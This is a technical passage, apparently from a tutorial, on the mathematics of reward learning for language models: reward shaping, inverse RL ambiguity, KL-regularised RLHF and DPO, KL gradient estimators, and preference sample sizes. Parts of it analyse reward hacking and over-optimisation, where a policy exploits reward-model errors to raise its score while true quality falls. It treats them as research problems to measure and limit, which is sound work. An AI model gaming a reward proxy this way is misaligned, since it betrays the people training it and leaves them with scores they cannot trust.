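Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, if the checkpoint has a potential of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222 and s and the end have zero, reaching the checkpoint still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.222 ≈ 0.2. Going back to s now adds −0.222 to the reward, which is worth −0.2 at the start of the loop because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so finishing is the best choice again.

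The proof that this works for any potential is one line of algebra. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the process continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers every return from s₀ by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, and the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen points out, this protects near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other transformation can make the agent's best policy the wrong one, unless the designer knows something more about the MDP.

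An implementation can also lose the guarantee when episodes end. If an episode stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, so terminal states must have zero potential, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. Suppose an agent can end an episode with a reward of 1 or a reward of 0.5, and the designer gives the second ending a potential of 1. With γ = 0.9, the second ending earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the agent prefers it.

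Sources differ on potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on an earlier result that the guarantee still holds under such changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. Which position is right depends on whether the terms in the telescoping sum cancel, and they do so only if the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. The terms cancel if the code stores each potential and reuses it one step later, but not if it recomputes the potential after an update in the middle of an episode.

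The theorem is about which policies are best, not how quickly the agent finds them. A bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of the Q-values. The ideal potential is therefore the optimal value function. In the original task, with no checkpoint bonus, that means a potential of 1 at s and 0.9 at the checkpoint. Finishing then earns 1 − 1 = 0, and going to the checkpoint earns 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. The agent receives the penalty for the detour immediately, so it doesn't have to work out how much the delay reduces its return.

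For language models, shaping can give feedback at every token without changing which response is best. *Length Value Model* contrasts this with a length penalty. Shaping based on predicted length adds the same total to every response to a prompt, so it can affect how the policy learns but not which response scores highest. A team that wants shorter responses needs the penalty, which changes the objective so that a response can score higher because it is shorter.

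### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that any given policy is optimal under many reward functions. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

In the checkpoint example, let f be the reward for finishing and b the reward for reaching the checkpoint, both unknown, and suppose a person always finishes at once. Finishing is optimal if f is at least b + 0.81f, the value of one detour, which simplifies to b ≤ 0.19f. Exactly half of all pairs (f, b) satisfy this. The person may value finishing and be indifferent to the checkpoint (f = 1, b = 0), value finishing and mildly enjoy the checkpoint (f = 1, b = 0.18), or be indifferent to finishing and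 hate the checkpoint (f = 0, b = −1). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the corresponding inequalities for larger problems from the Bellman equation.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this means maximizing 0.19f − b, which gives f = 1 and b = −1, but nothing in the data shows that the person dislikes the checkpoint that much.

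A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their reward than one who always chooses the best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds of choosing one action over another are β times the difference in their Q-values. If β is 1 and the person finishes 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds of finishing are 1.0. The possible rewards then lie on the line 0.19f − b = 1, whereas error-free choices would only narrow them to a half-plane.

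More observation will not shrink the line to a point. Moving along it adds some number k to f and 0.19k to b, which is potential-based shaping with a potential of −k at s and −0.9k at the checkpoint. The result is general. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all their values equally leaves behaviour unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables of states and actions to much more general spaces, so the ambiguity is not limited to toy problems.

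Extra assumptions can remove this ambiguity. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state rules out most shaping, because shaping would make the reward depend on the action as well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition on the transition probabilities under which such a reward is determined up to an additive constant. The researcher has to justify the assumption on other grounds, since the behaviour can't confirm it.

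### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful reference on this question, and it covers comparisons as well as demonstrations. It treats a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. An application, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same output.

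The table lists their main results for a fixed environment. "Redistribution" means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average reward the same. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two places, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same effect on a demonstrator's behaviour as rewards of 2 and 0.

| Data source, in unlimited quantity | What remains undetermined |
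|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential-based shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
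| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the reward; in some environments, everything except its sign and order |

The telescoping sum explains the third and fourth rows. Shaping lowers a complete trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state. Any such change would show up in exact returns, but not in comparisons if it were the same for every trajectory. Fragments are more informative because a labeller can, in principle, compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. If the labeller prefers the step 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, the step's reward is 1.

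Error-free comparisons reveal less about reward than noisy ones because only a labeller's inconsistency reveals the size of a difference, and size matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always earns 0.6 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first is better because the second averages 0.5. If the first earned 0.4 instead, the second would be better, but the three outcomes would still rank in the same order, so error-free comparisons of them could not distinguish the two cases. In a language model, appending a token involves no chance, so the order of responses would be enough to identify the best response to a prompt. Size matters again once training includes a KL penalty.

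Skalse and colleagues found that the ambiguity of most data sources, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons, is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. For example, every pair of rewards on the line 0.19f − b = 1 makes finishing better than a detour by exactly 1, so a researcher who only wants an agent to do this task well can use any of them.

These are limits on what a perfect algorithm could learn from unlimited data when the researcher has the right model of the person. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The second and fifth rows in particular depend on the exact form of the noise, so I would use the table mainly to identify what a dataset can't provide, and be much more cautious about using it to conclude that a dataset is sufficient.

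### When the environment changes

Ambiguity that was harmless in training can change which action is best in another environment. The pairs f = 1, b = −0.81 and f = −2, b = −1.38 lie on the same line and fit the data equally well, since both predict that the person finishes 73 per cent of the time. If a redesign makes the checkpoint end the episode, finishing is still better under the first pair, at 1 against −0.81, but the checkpoint is better under the second, at −1.38 against −2.

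Redistribution can cause worse failures. Suppose that in training an action leads to a good outcome 99 per cent of the time and to an accident 1 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 2 for the good outcome and −98 for the accident. If accidents happen 10 per cent of the time after deployment, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −8. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities differ, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. This result requires a reward that depends on where the action leads, but the checkpoint failure can occur without that dependence, so removing it from the reward function is not a complete solution.

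Observing the person in both environments helps. If they choose finishing over the redesigned checkpoint 88 per cent of the time, then f − b = 2. Together with 0.19f − b = 1, this gives f = 1.23 and b = −0.77. Skalse and colleagues conclude that data from several environments may reduce ambiguity more than mixing several kinds of feedback from one environment, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities. The calculation still assumes that the person understands how both environments work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the case where an agent's beliefs about the world are also unknown, which further limits what an observer can predict in new conditions.

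The same reasoning applies to attempts to recover a reward from a language model that has been through RLHF. *IR³* (2026) does this to look for reward hacking. It trains a network to pick out the RLHF-trained model's response from among responses by the original model, so the recovered reward reflects how much more likely RLHF made each response. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can explain the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on failures. This may well give a better estimate from limited data, but reweighting the same comparisons cannot distinguish two rewards that predict identical choices.

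If a reward model scores every token but labellers compared only complete responses, the token with the highest score isn't necessarily one that labellers liked. Their choices depend only on each response's total reward, and shaping can move reward between tokens without changing any total. For example, a three-token response with a total of 1 might have token rewards of 0, 0 and 1 or of 5, −2 and −2, and the comparisons can't distinguish between the two.

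## Convex and KL-regularised optimisation

RLHF maximises the expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution that a student can derive in half a page. Rearranging the solution gives DPO, and the same formula helps explain why the penalty sometimes fails to protect against errors in the reward model. The derivation uses only material from the first weeks of a convex optimisation course, so a student can leave duality theory and numerical solvers for later.

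### A problem with one best answer

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible policies for one prompt form a convex set, because any weighted average of two policies is also a policy. With three possible responses, a policy is three non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and all such triples form a triangle called the probability simplex.

A function is concave if the line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph, and convex if it never passes below. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is

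J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expected score is linear in the probabilities, and the KL divergence is strictly convex because x log x has a positive second derivative, 1/x. Subtracting the KL penalty from the expected score therefore makes J strictly concave, so J has exactly one maximum.

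The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the maximum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't increase the objective. Adding probability must therefore change the objective at the same rate for every response, and this rate is the multiplier, λ.

1. The derivative of J with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. Set it equal to λ.
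2. Rearranging gives log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β. The last term is the same for every response.
3. Exponentiating gives π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is a constant.
4. The probabilities sum to 1 only if Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This solution, π*, is an exponential tilting of the reference policy. It gives positive probability to every response the reference policy could produce, because the derivative in the first step grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero.

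Suppose the reference policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), whose KL divergence from the reference is 0.32. Halving β to 0.5 squares the multipliers, which changes the policy to (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) and raises the KL divergence to 0.92.

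The expected score rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35 and then to 1.76. The first 0.32 of KL adds 0.65 points, while the next 0.59 adds only 0.41. At the optimum, a small increase in KL raises the expected score by β times that increase. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a coefficient tuned for one reward model can be far too small for another with a wider range of scores.

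A second proof needs no calculus. Substituting the solution back into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are the same, π* is the best policy. The formula also gives how far J falls below its maximum under any other policy. With β = 1, a policy that always answers C has an expected score of 2 and a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 5 = 1.61, so J = 0.39. The maximum is log 2.79 = 1.03, and the shortfall of 0.64 equals −log 0.53, the policy's KL divergence from π*.

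### When the policy is a neural network

Computing the normalising constant Z is infeasible for a language model because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens alone. Practitioners instead adjust the parameters of a network with the policy gradient, and most of the guarantees of convex optimisation no longer apply.

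The objective is concave in the probabilities but not in the parameters. Suppose there are two responses with scores 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = −10 the gradient of the expected score is about 0.00005, so training barely changes θ even though almost all the reward is still available. Adding a KL penalty doesn't restore concavity, because the penalised objective J levels off as θ goes to either extreme, and a concave function can't do that unless it is constant. A training run may therefore stop at a local maximum, and two runs may stop in different places. A network also shares its parameters across prompts, so it may not be able to represent the exact solution for all of them at once.

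The formula for the shortfall still holds for every policy, including a badly trained one. Aouad and colleagues approximated π* without training a policy, by drawing 8,192 responses to each test prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). This separates the effect of the reward model's errors from failures of training, although a trained policy may never reach the optimum that the weights approximate.

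### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the same equation for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms of the tilted solution and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so β log Z cancels. If y₁ is the response a labeller preferred and y₂ the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is the logistic function of

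β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

DPO replaces π* with the network being trained and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. In the example with β = 1, C's log-ratio is log(0.53/0.2) = 0.97 and B's is log(0.29/0.3) = −0.03. Each log-ratio is lower than the corresponding score by the same amount, log Z = 1.03, so their difference is 1, the true gap between the scores.

Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt (see the section on choice models). DPO sets this constant so that the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this choice does not rule out any reward function that the comparisons could support.

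The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- Labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to rankings.
- The best policy is the one that maximises J, with this particular divergence and this value of β.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The network can represent π*, and the comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine it.

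In practice the last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose labellers compare only A and B. The policies (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and (0.018, 0.029, 0.953) then have the same DPO loss, because the ratio of A to B is the same in both. But the first is 0.32 nats from the reference policy and the second is 1.36. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The DPO loss has no term for C, whereas in RLHF the policy generates its own responses during training, so it would produce C and incur the KL penalty.

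The coefficient β also limits drift from the reference policy less in DPO than its role in the derivation suggests. If each pair has only one label and the network can fit every pair separately, the scores go to infinity for any β, as described in the section on choice models. How far the policy drifts then depends on the length of training.

DPO and RLHF have the same theoretical optimum but can reach different policies, which illustrates the previous section's point about training. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods over 22 training runs in which a model had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. These models had at most 6 billion parameters,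 and the comparison depends on how well the team tuned PPO.

### The two directions of KL, and other divergences

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π‖π_ref) averages the log-ratio over responses from the trained policy, so it is large when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely would. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over responses from the reference policy, so it penalises the trained policy for making those responses much less likely. If the trained policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite, while KL(π‖π_ref) can stay small.

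The two are almost equal when the policies are close. In the running example, they are 0.32 and 0.33 at β = 1, 0.92 and 1.21 at β = 0.5, and 1.47 and 3.62 at β = 0.25.

Using KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty also changes the best policy, which becomes βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.25, this gives the worst response, A, a probability of 6 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent under exponential tilting. A team might prefer this if it wants to preserve varied outputs, but probably not if it wants to eliminate a harmful response.

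Papers disagree about which KL divergence is the "reverse" one, so it's worth writing out the arguments in full. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) follows the common convention and uses "reverse KL" for KL(π‖π_ref), while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).

Both belong to a family called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from the reference policy. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives KL(π‖π_ref), and f(x) = −log x gives KL(π_ref‖π). The Lagrange argument works as before and leads to

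π(y) = π_ref(y) g((r(y) − λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f. For x log x, g is an exponential, which recovers the earlier solution. Wu and colleagues state the conditions: the reference policy must give every response a positive probability, the derivative of f must be invertible, and zero must lie outside the derivative's domain. The chi-squared divergence, f(x) = (x − 1)², fails the last condition. Its g is a straight line, which can give negative probabilities, so the solution has to set some of them to zero.

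Adding the two functions gives f(x) = x log x + (x − 1)², which defines the mixed chi-squared divergence. This divergence satisfies the conditions and makes the policy much less sensitive to extreme scores than KL does. Suppose β = 1, one response keeps its reference probability, and another scores 10 points higher. Under KL, the second response becomes about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference policy. Under the mixed divergence, it becomes about five times more likely. The smaller increase limits the damage if the score is wrong, but it equally limits the gain for a response that deserves the 10 extra points. Wu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which the mixed divergence reduced over-optimisation.

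### Estimating KL, and differentiating the estimate

The first section gave two sample estimators of KL, the log-ratio and r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Programmers sometimes use a third, half the square of the log-ratio. It is biased, but when the policies are close it varies less from sample to sample than the log-ratio. Tang and Munos compared the three on a problem with 100 possible responses and found that r − 1 − log r had the lowest error overall.

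An estimator of the KL divergence that works well for monitoring a training run can still be wrong to use as a penalty. Changing the policy's parameters affects the KL divergence in two ways, by changing the log-ratio of each response and by changing how often the policy produces that response. If a programmer adds the estimate to the loss and lets PyTorch differentiate it on a fixed sample, the gradient captures only the first effect.

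A case with two responses makes a good exercise. Suppose the policy produces each half the time, the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and θ is the policy's log-odds of the first response. The table shows the average gradient with respect to θ.

| Method | Average gradient | Divergence with that gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.35 | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| Differentiate the log-ratio | 0 | None |
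| Differentiate r − 1 − log r | 0.30 | KL(π_ref‖π) |
| Differentiate half the squared log-ratio | 0.35 | KL(π‖π_ref) |

Tang and Munos proved that this pattern is general. Only the biased estimator has the right gradient. Differentiating the log-ratio adds noise to the gradient but no regularisation. Differentiating r − 1 − log r penalises KL in the other direction, and that penalty comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which is there to reduce variance.

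The usual way to avoid the problem is to subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward, treat the result as a fixed number, and apply the policy gradient, which accounts for the change in how often each response occurs. Rafailov and colleagues call this the standard approach. Tang and Munos found the error in open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

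The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An early token changes the context for later tokens, and therefore their divergences. A loss that treats each token separately ignores this effect, so it gives only part of the gradient even if its estimator for each token is correct.

How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems while keeping it close to the reference policy. Differentiating r − 1 − log r gave much the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient, as the close values of 0.32 and 0.33 in the example would suggest. When they differentiated the log-ratio instead, the policy drifted further for the same reward, whatever the coefficient. They then tried to pull an 8-billion-parameter model towards a 70-billion-parameter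 one, starting from a large divergence. The r − 1 − log r loss made little progress, and the full sequence-level gradient did better than the best token-level version. They suspect that long reinforcement learning runs will also show a difference, but left that for later experiments. Other researchers treat the r − 1 − log r loss as a legitimate penalty, which is reasonable if the programmer knows which penalty the code applies.

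### Over-optimisation

Even a perfect optimiser can make the true outcome worse. Suppose the reward model scores B correctly but gives C a reward of 2 when its true reward is 0.3. The table shows how the exact solution changes as β falls.

| β | Policy (A, B, C) | KL from reference | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
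| 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | (0.00, 0.03, 0.97) | 1.47 | 1.97 | 0.32 |

At first C gains probability mostly from A, which is worse than C, so the true reward rises. Later C gains probability from B, which is better than C, and the true reward falls below its starting point. The expected score rises throughout.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, explains the mechanism using the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. Under exponential tilting, this ratio equals their ratio under the reference policy times exp(score gap/β), so an error in the score gap changes it exponentially. At β = 0.5, overrating an output by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored output by 7.4. Errors that preserve the ranking of two outputs do less harm, since the better one still gains probability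 relative to the worse one.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in the 2022 experiments described in the first section, using reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed d(a − b log d) instead of the parabola they found for best-of-n. Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constant a hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while b varied smoothly with it, so the team could predict the peak for a new size. The formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

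Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a limit of 10 nats allows a different amount of optimisation in each method. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward. The true score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the policy's reward-model score at any given KL divergence but did not improve the true score at that KL. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. This fits the mathematics, since exponential tilting gives the highest *reward-model* score for a given KL but does not guarantee a better true score. Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

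### When errors are heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of a score above x under the reference policy is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, the average score is 1.5 and scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average score of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average is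 again about 16.5, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. By moving a little probability far enough into the tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

This fails if the tail is light. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), both of these policies raise the average by about 10 and have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The general proof for heavy tails follows the same steps. Giving probability c/t to scores above t raises the average by at least about c, with a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the original probability of such a score. Because log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

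The derivation of π* also fails when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. Z, the average of exp(r/β) under that policy, is then infinite for every β, so J has no maximum.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of an unlimited score and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". Their result shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and they thought it more likely that score and KL would both grow. They were more worried about set-ups that hold KL at a fixed target. They argued informally that the easiest way to raise the score in these set-ups may be to make rare hacks more extreme and let ordinary quality fall.

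They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected true quality without limit. The tilting factor exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of one factor for quality and one for error. Because quality and error are independent, tilting by the error doesn't change the distribution of quality.

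Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average quality above 1.

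To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for a chat model's responses looked roughly normally distributed, and scores for random strings of tokens gave no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best such string 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These models therefore showed no sign of the catastrophic case, though a stronger search might have found worse strings.

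Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. The three-response example fits this explanation. Its scores are bounded, so its tails can't be heavy, and the decline comes from a large error on a mediocre response. Limiting the range of scores prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary over-optimisation. It can also create a new error if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

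### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In later work, Aouad and colleagues conclude from the two limits described in the first section that the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, would only about double the budget, because the logarithm rises from 6.4 to 12.6.

Their experiments support the predicted growth of the peak reward with data, which is indirect evidence for the rule about the budget. The curve fitted well for both best-of-n and exponential tilting, and for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It fitted slightly less closely, but still well, when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. Log M fitted slightly better than its square root for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The team used no human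 labels and trained no policies, so the result can't replace a held-out human evaluation when choosing β.

Researchers now also test defences other than KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared a KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference policy. The researchers tuned the strength of each method at each model size. Training with no regularisation usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. A KL penalty did reasonably well, and gradient regularisation did better in most cases. With the most accurate reward model, however, a KL penalty did slightly better than gradient regularisation when the researchers periodically reset its reference policy to the current policy.

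If the unregularised runs continued past their peak true reward, the benefit of a KL penalty here is consistent with the 2022 finding that the penalty works like early stopping. An experimenter can check this by recording the true reward throughout training and comparing methods at the same KL as well as at the end.

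## Statistical learning theory: how much preference data is enough

Optimisation exploits a reward model's errors, as the previous section showed. Statistical learning theory relates the size of those errors to the number of comparisons used to train the model and to the quality of the resulting policy. The link from data to average error is well understood, but the link from average error to policy quality is much weaker, because training favours responses whose scores are too high, and labellers may have compared those responses only a few times. To follow both links, a student needs the union bound, one other inequality and a short argument about confidence intervals.

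### Counting comparisons

A reward model makes an error when it gives the higher score to the response the labeller rejected. Its generalisation error is the rate of such errors on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. The error rate on the training data itself is usually lower, because the model was fitted to those comparisons.

Concentration inequalities limit the chance that an average of independent observations falls far from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality covers n independent observations between 0 and 1:

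P(|average − expected value| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by c) to the exponential of the sum. Because the terms are independent, the mean of this exponential is the product of the means of the terms' exponentials.

A reward model's measured error rate is its average score over the comparisons, where each one it gets wrong counts as 1 and each one it gets right counts as 0. For a single model chosen in advance, 738 comparisons are enough to put the measured rate within 0.05 of the generalisation error with 95 per cent probability.

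Choosing among 1,000 candidate models takes more data, because the candidate with the lowest measured error may just have been lucky. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 gives

n ≥ log(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,120

With 2,120 comparisons, all 1,000 measured error rates are probably within 0.05 of the true rates at the same time, which is called uniform convergence. The candidate with the lowest measured error then has a generalisation error at most 0.10 above that of the best candidate, because its measured error may be 0.05 too low and the best candidate's 0.05 too high.

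A million candidates would need only about 3,500 comparisons, because the number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 has a larger effect and requires about 8,480 comparisons.

The bound assumes that the comparisons are independent, that they come from the distribution on which the team will use the model, and that nobody chose the candidates by looking at the data. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, so a cautious team counts rankings rather than pairs. The bound also doesn't guarantee that any candidate is good, since all 1,000 might be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

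### Why the count is uninformative for large networks

A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is one of 2^(16 billion) possible networks. If all of them count as candidates, the same formula gives a requirement of about 2.2 trillion comparisons. Yet 43,008 pairs were enough for a 3-billion-parameter reward model in one set of experiments described in the first section. The bound is correct but very loose because it covers every possible network, including those that training would never reach from a pretrained language model.

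Covering numbers improve on raw counting by treating two reward functions as the same if their scores differ by at most a small ε on every response. The covering number is how many functions are needed to represent the rest. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of linear functions with d weights of total size at most R. Their covering number is of order (1 + R/ε)^d, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. This helps if a team trains only the last layer of a network, but d is again in the billions if it trains every layer.

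Held-out data avoid the problem because the network is a single fixed candidate once training has finished. 738 fresh comparisons are then enough to estimate its error rate to within 0.05, however large the network is. If the team uses the same held-out set to choose among 1,000 checkpoints and settings, the number needed goes back up to 2,120. This is probably the most common use of the union bound in practice.

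### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

Suppose A has beaten B in 650 of 1,000 comparisons. Its score relative to B is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, with a standard error of 0.07. C has beaten B in three of four comparisons, which gives a score of 1.10 and a standard error of 1.15. A policy that picks the highest estimate will pick C. The lower ends of the 95 per cent intervals are 0.49 for A and −1.16 for C, so a policy that picks the highest lower bound will pick A. (The normal approximation is crude for four comparisons, but an exact interval for C's win rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent and leads to the same choice.)

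If C were exactly as good as B, it would still win at least three of four comparisons 31 per cent of the time. Among 100 such responses, about six would win all four and get infinite maximum likelihood scores. The response with the highest estimate would then almost always be one that had been lucky.

The average error doesn't reveal this. Only 4 of the 1,004 comparisons involve C, so getting all four wrong would add at most 0.4 percentage points to the error rate.

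Picking the highest lower bound is a simple form of pessimism. If every interval contains the true score, three steps limit what the policy can lose:

1. The chosen response's true score is at least its lower bound.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the best response's lower bound, or the policy would have chosen the best response instead.
3. The best response's lower bound is below its true score by at most the width of its interval.

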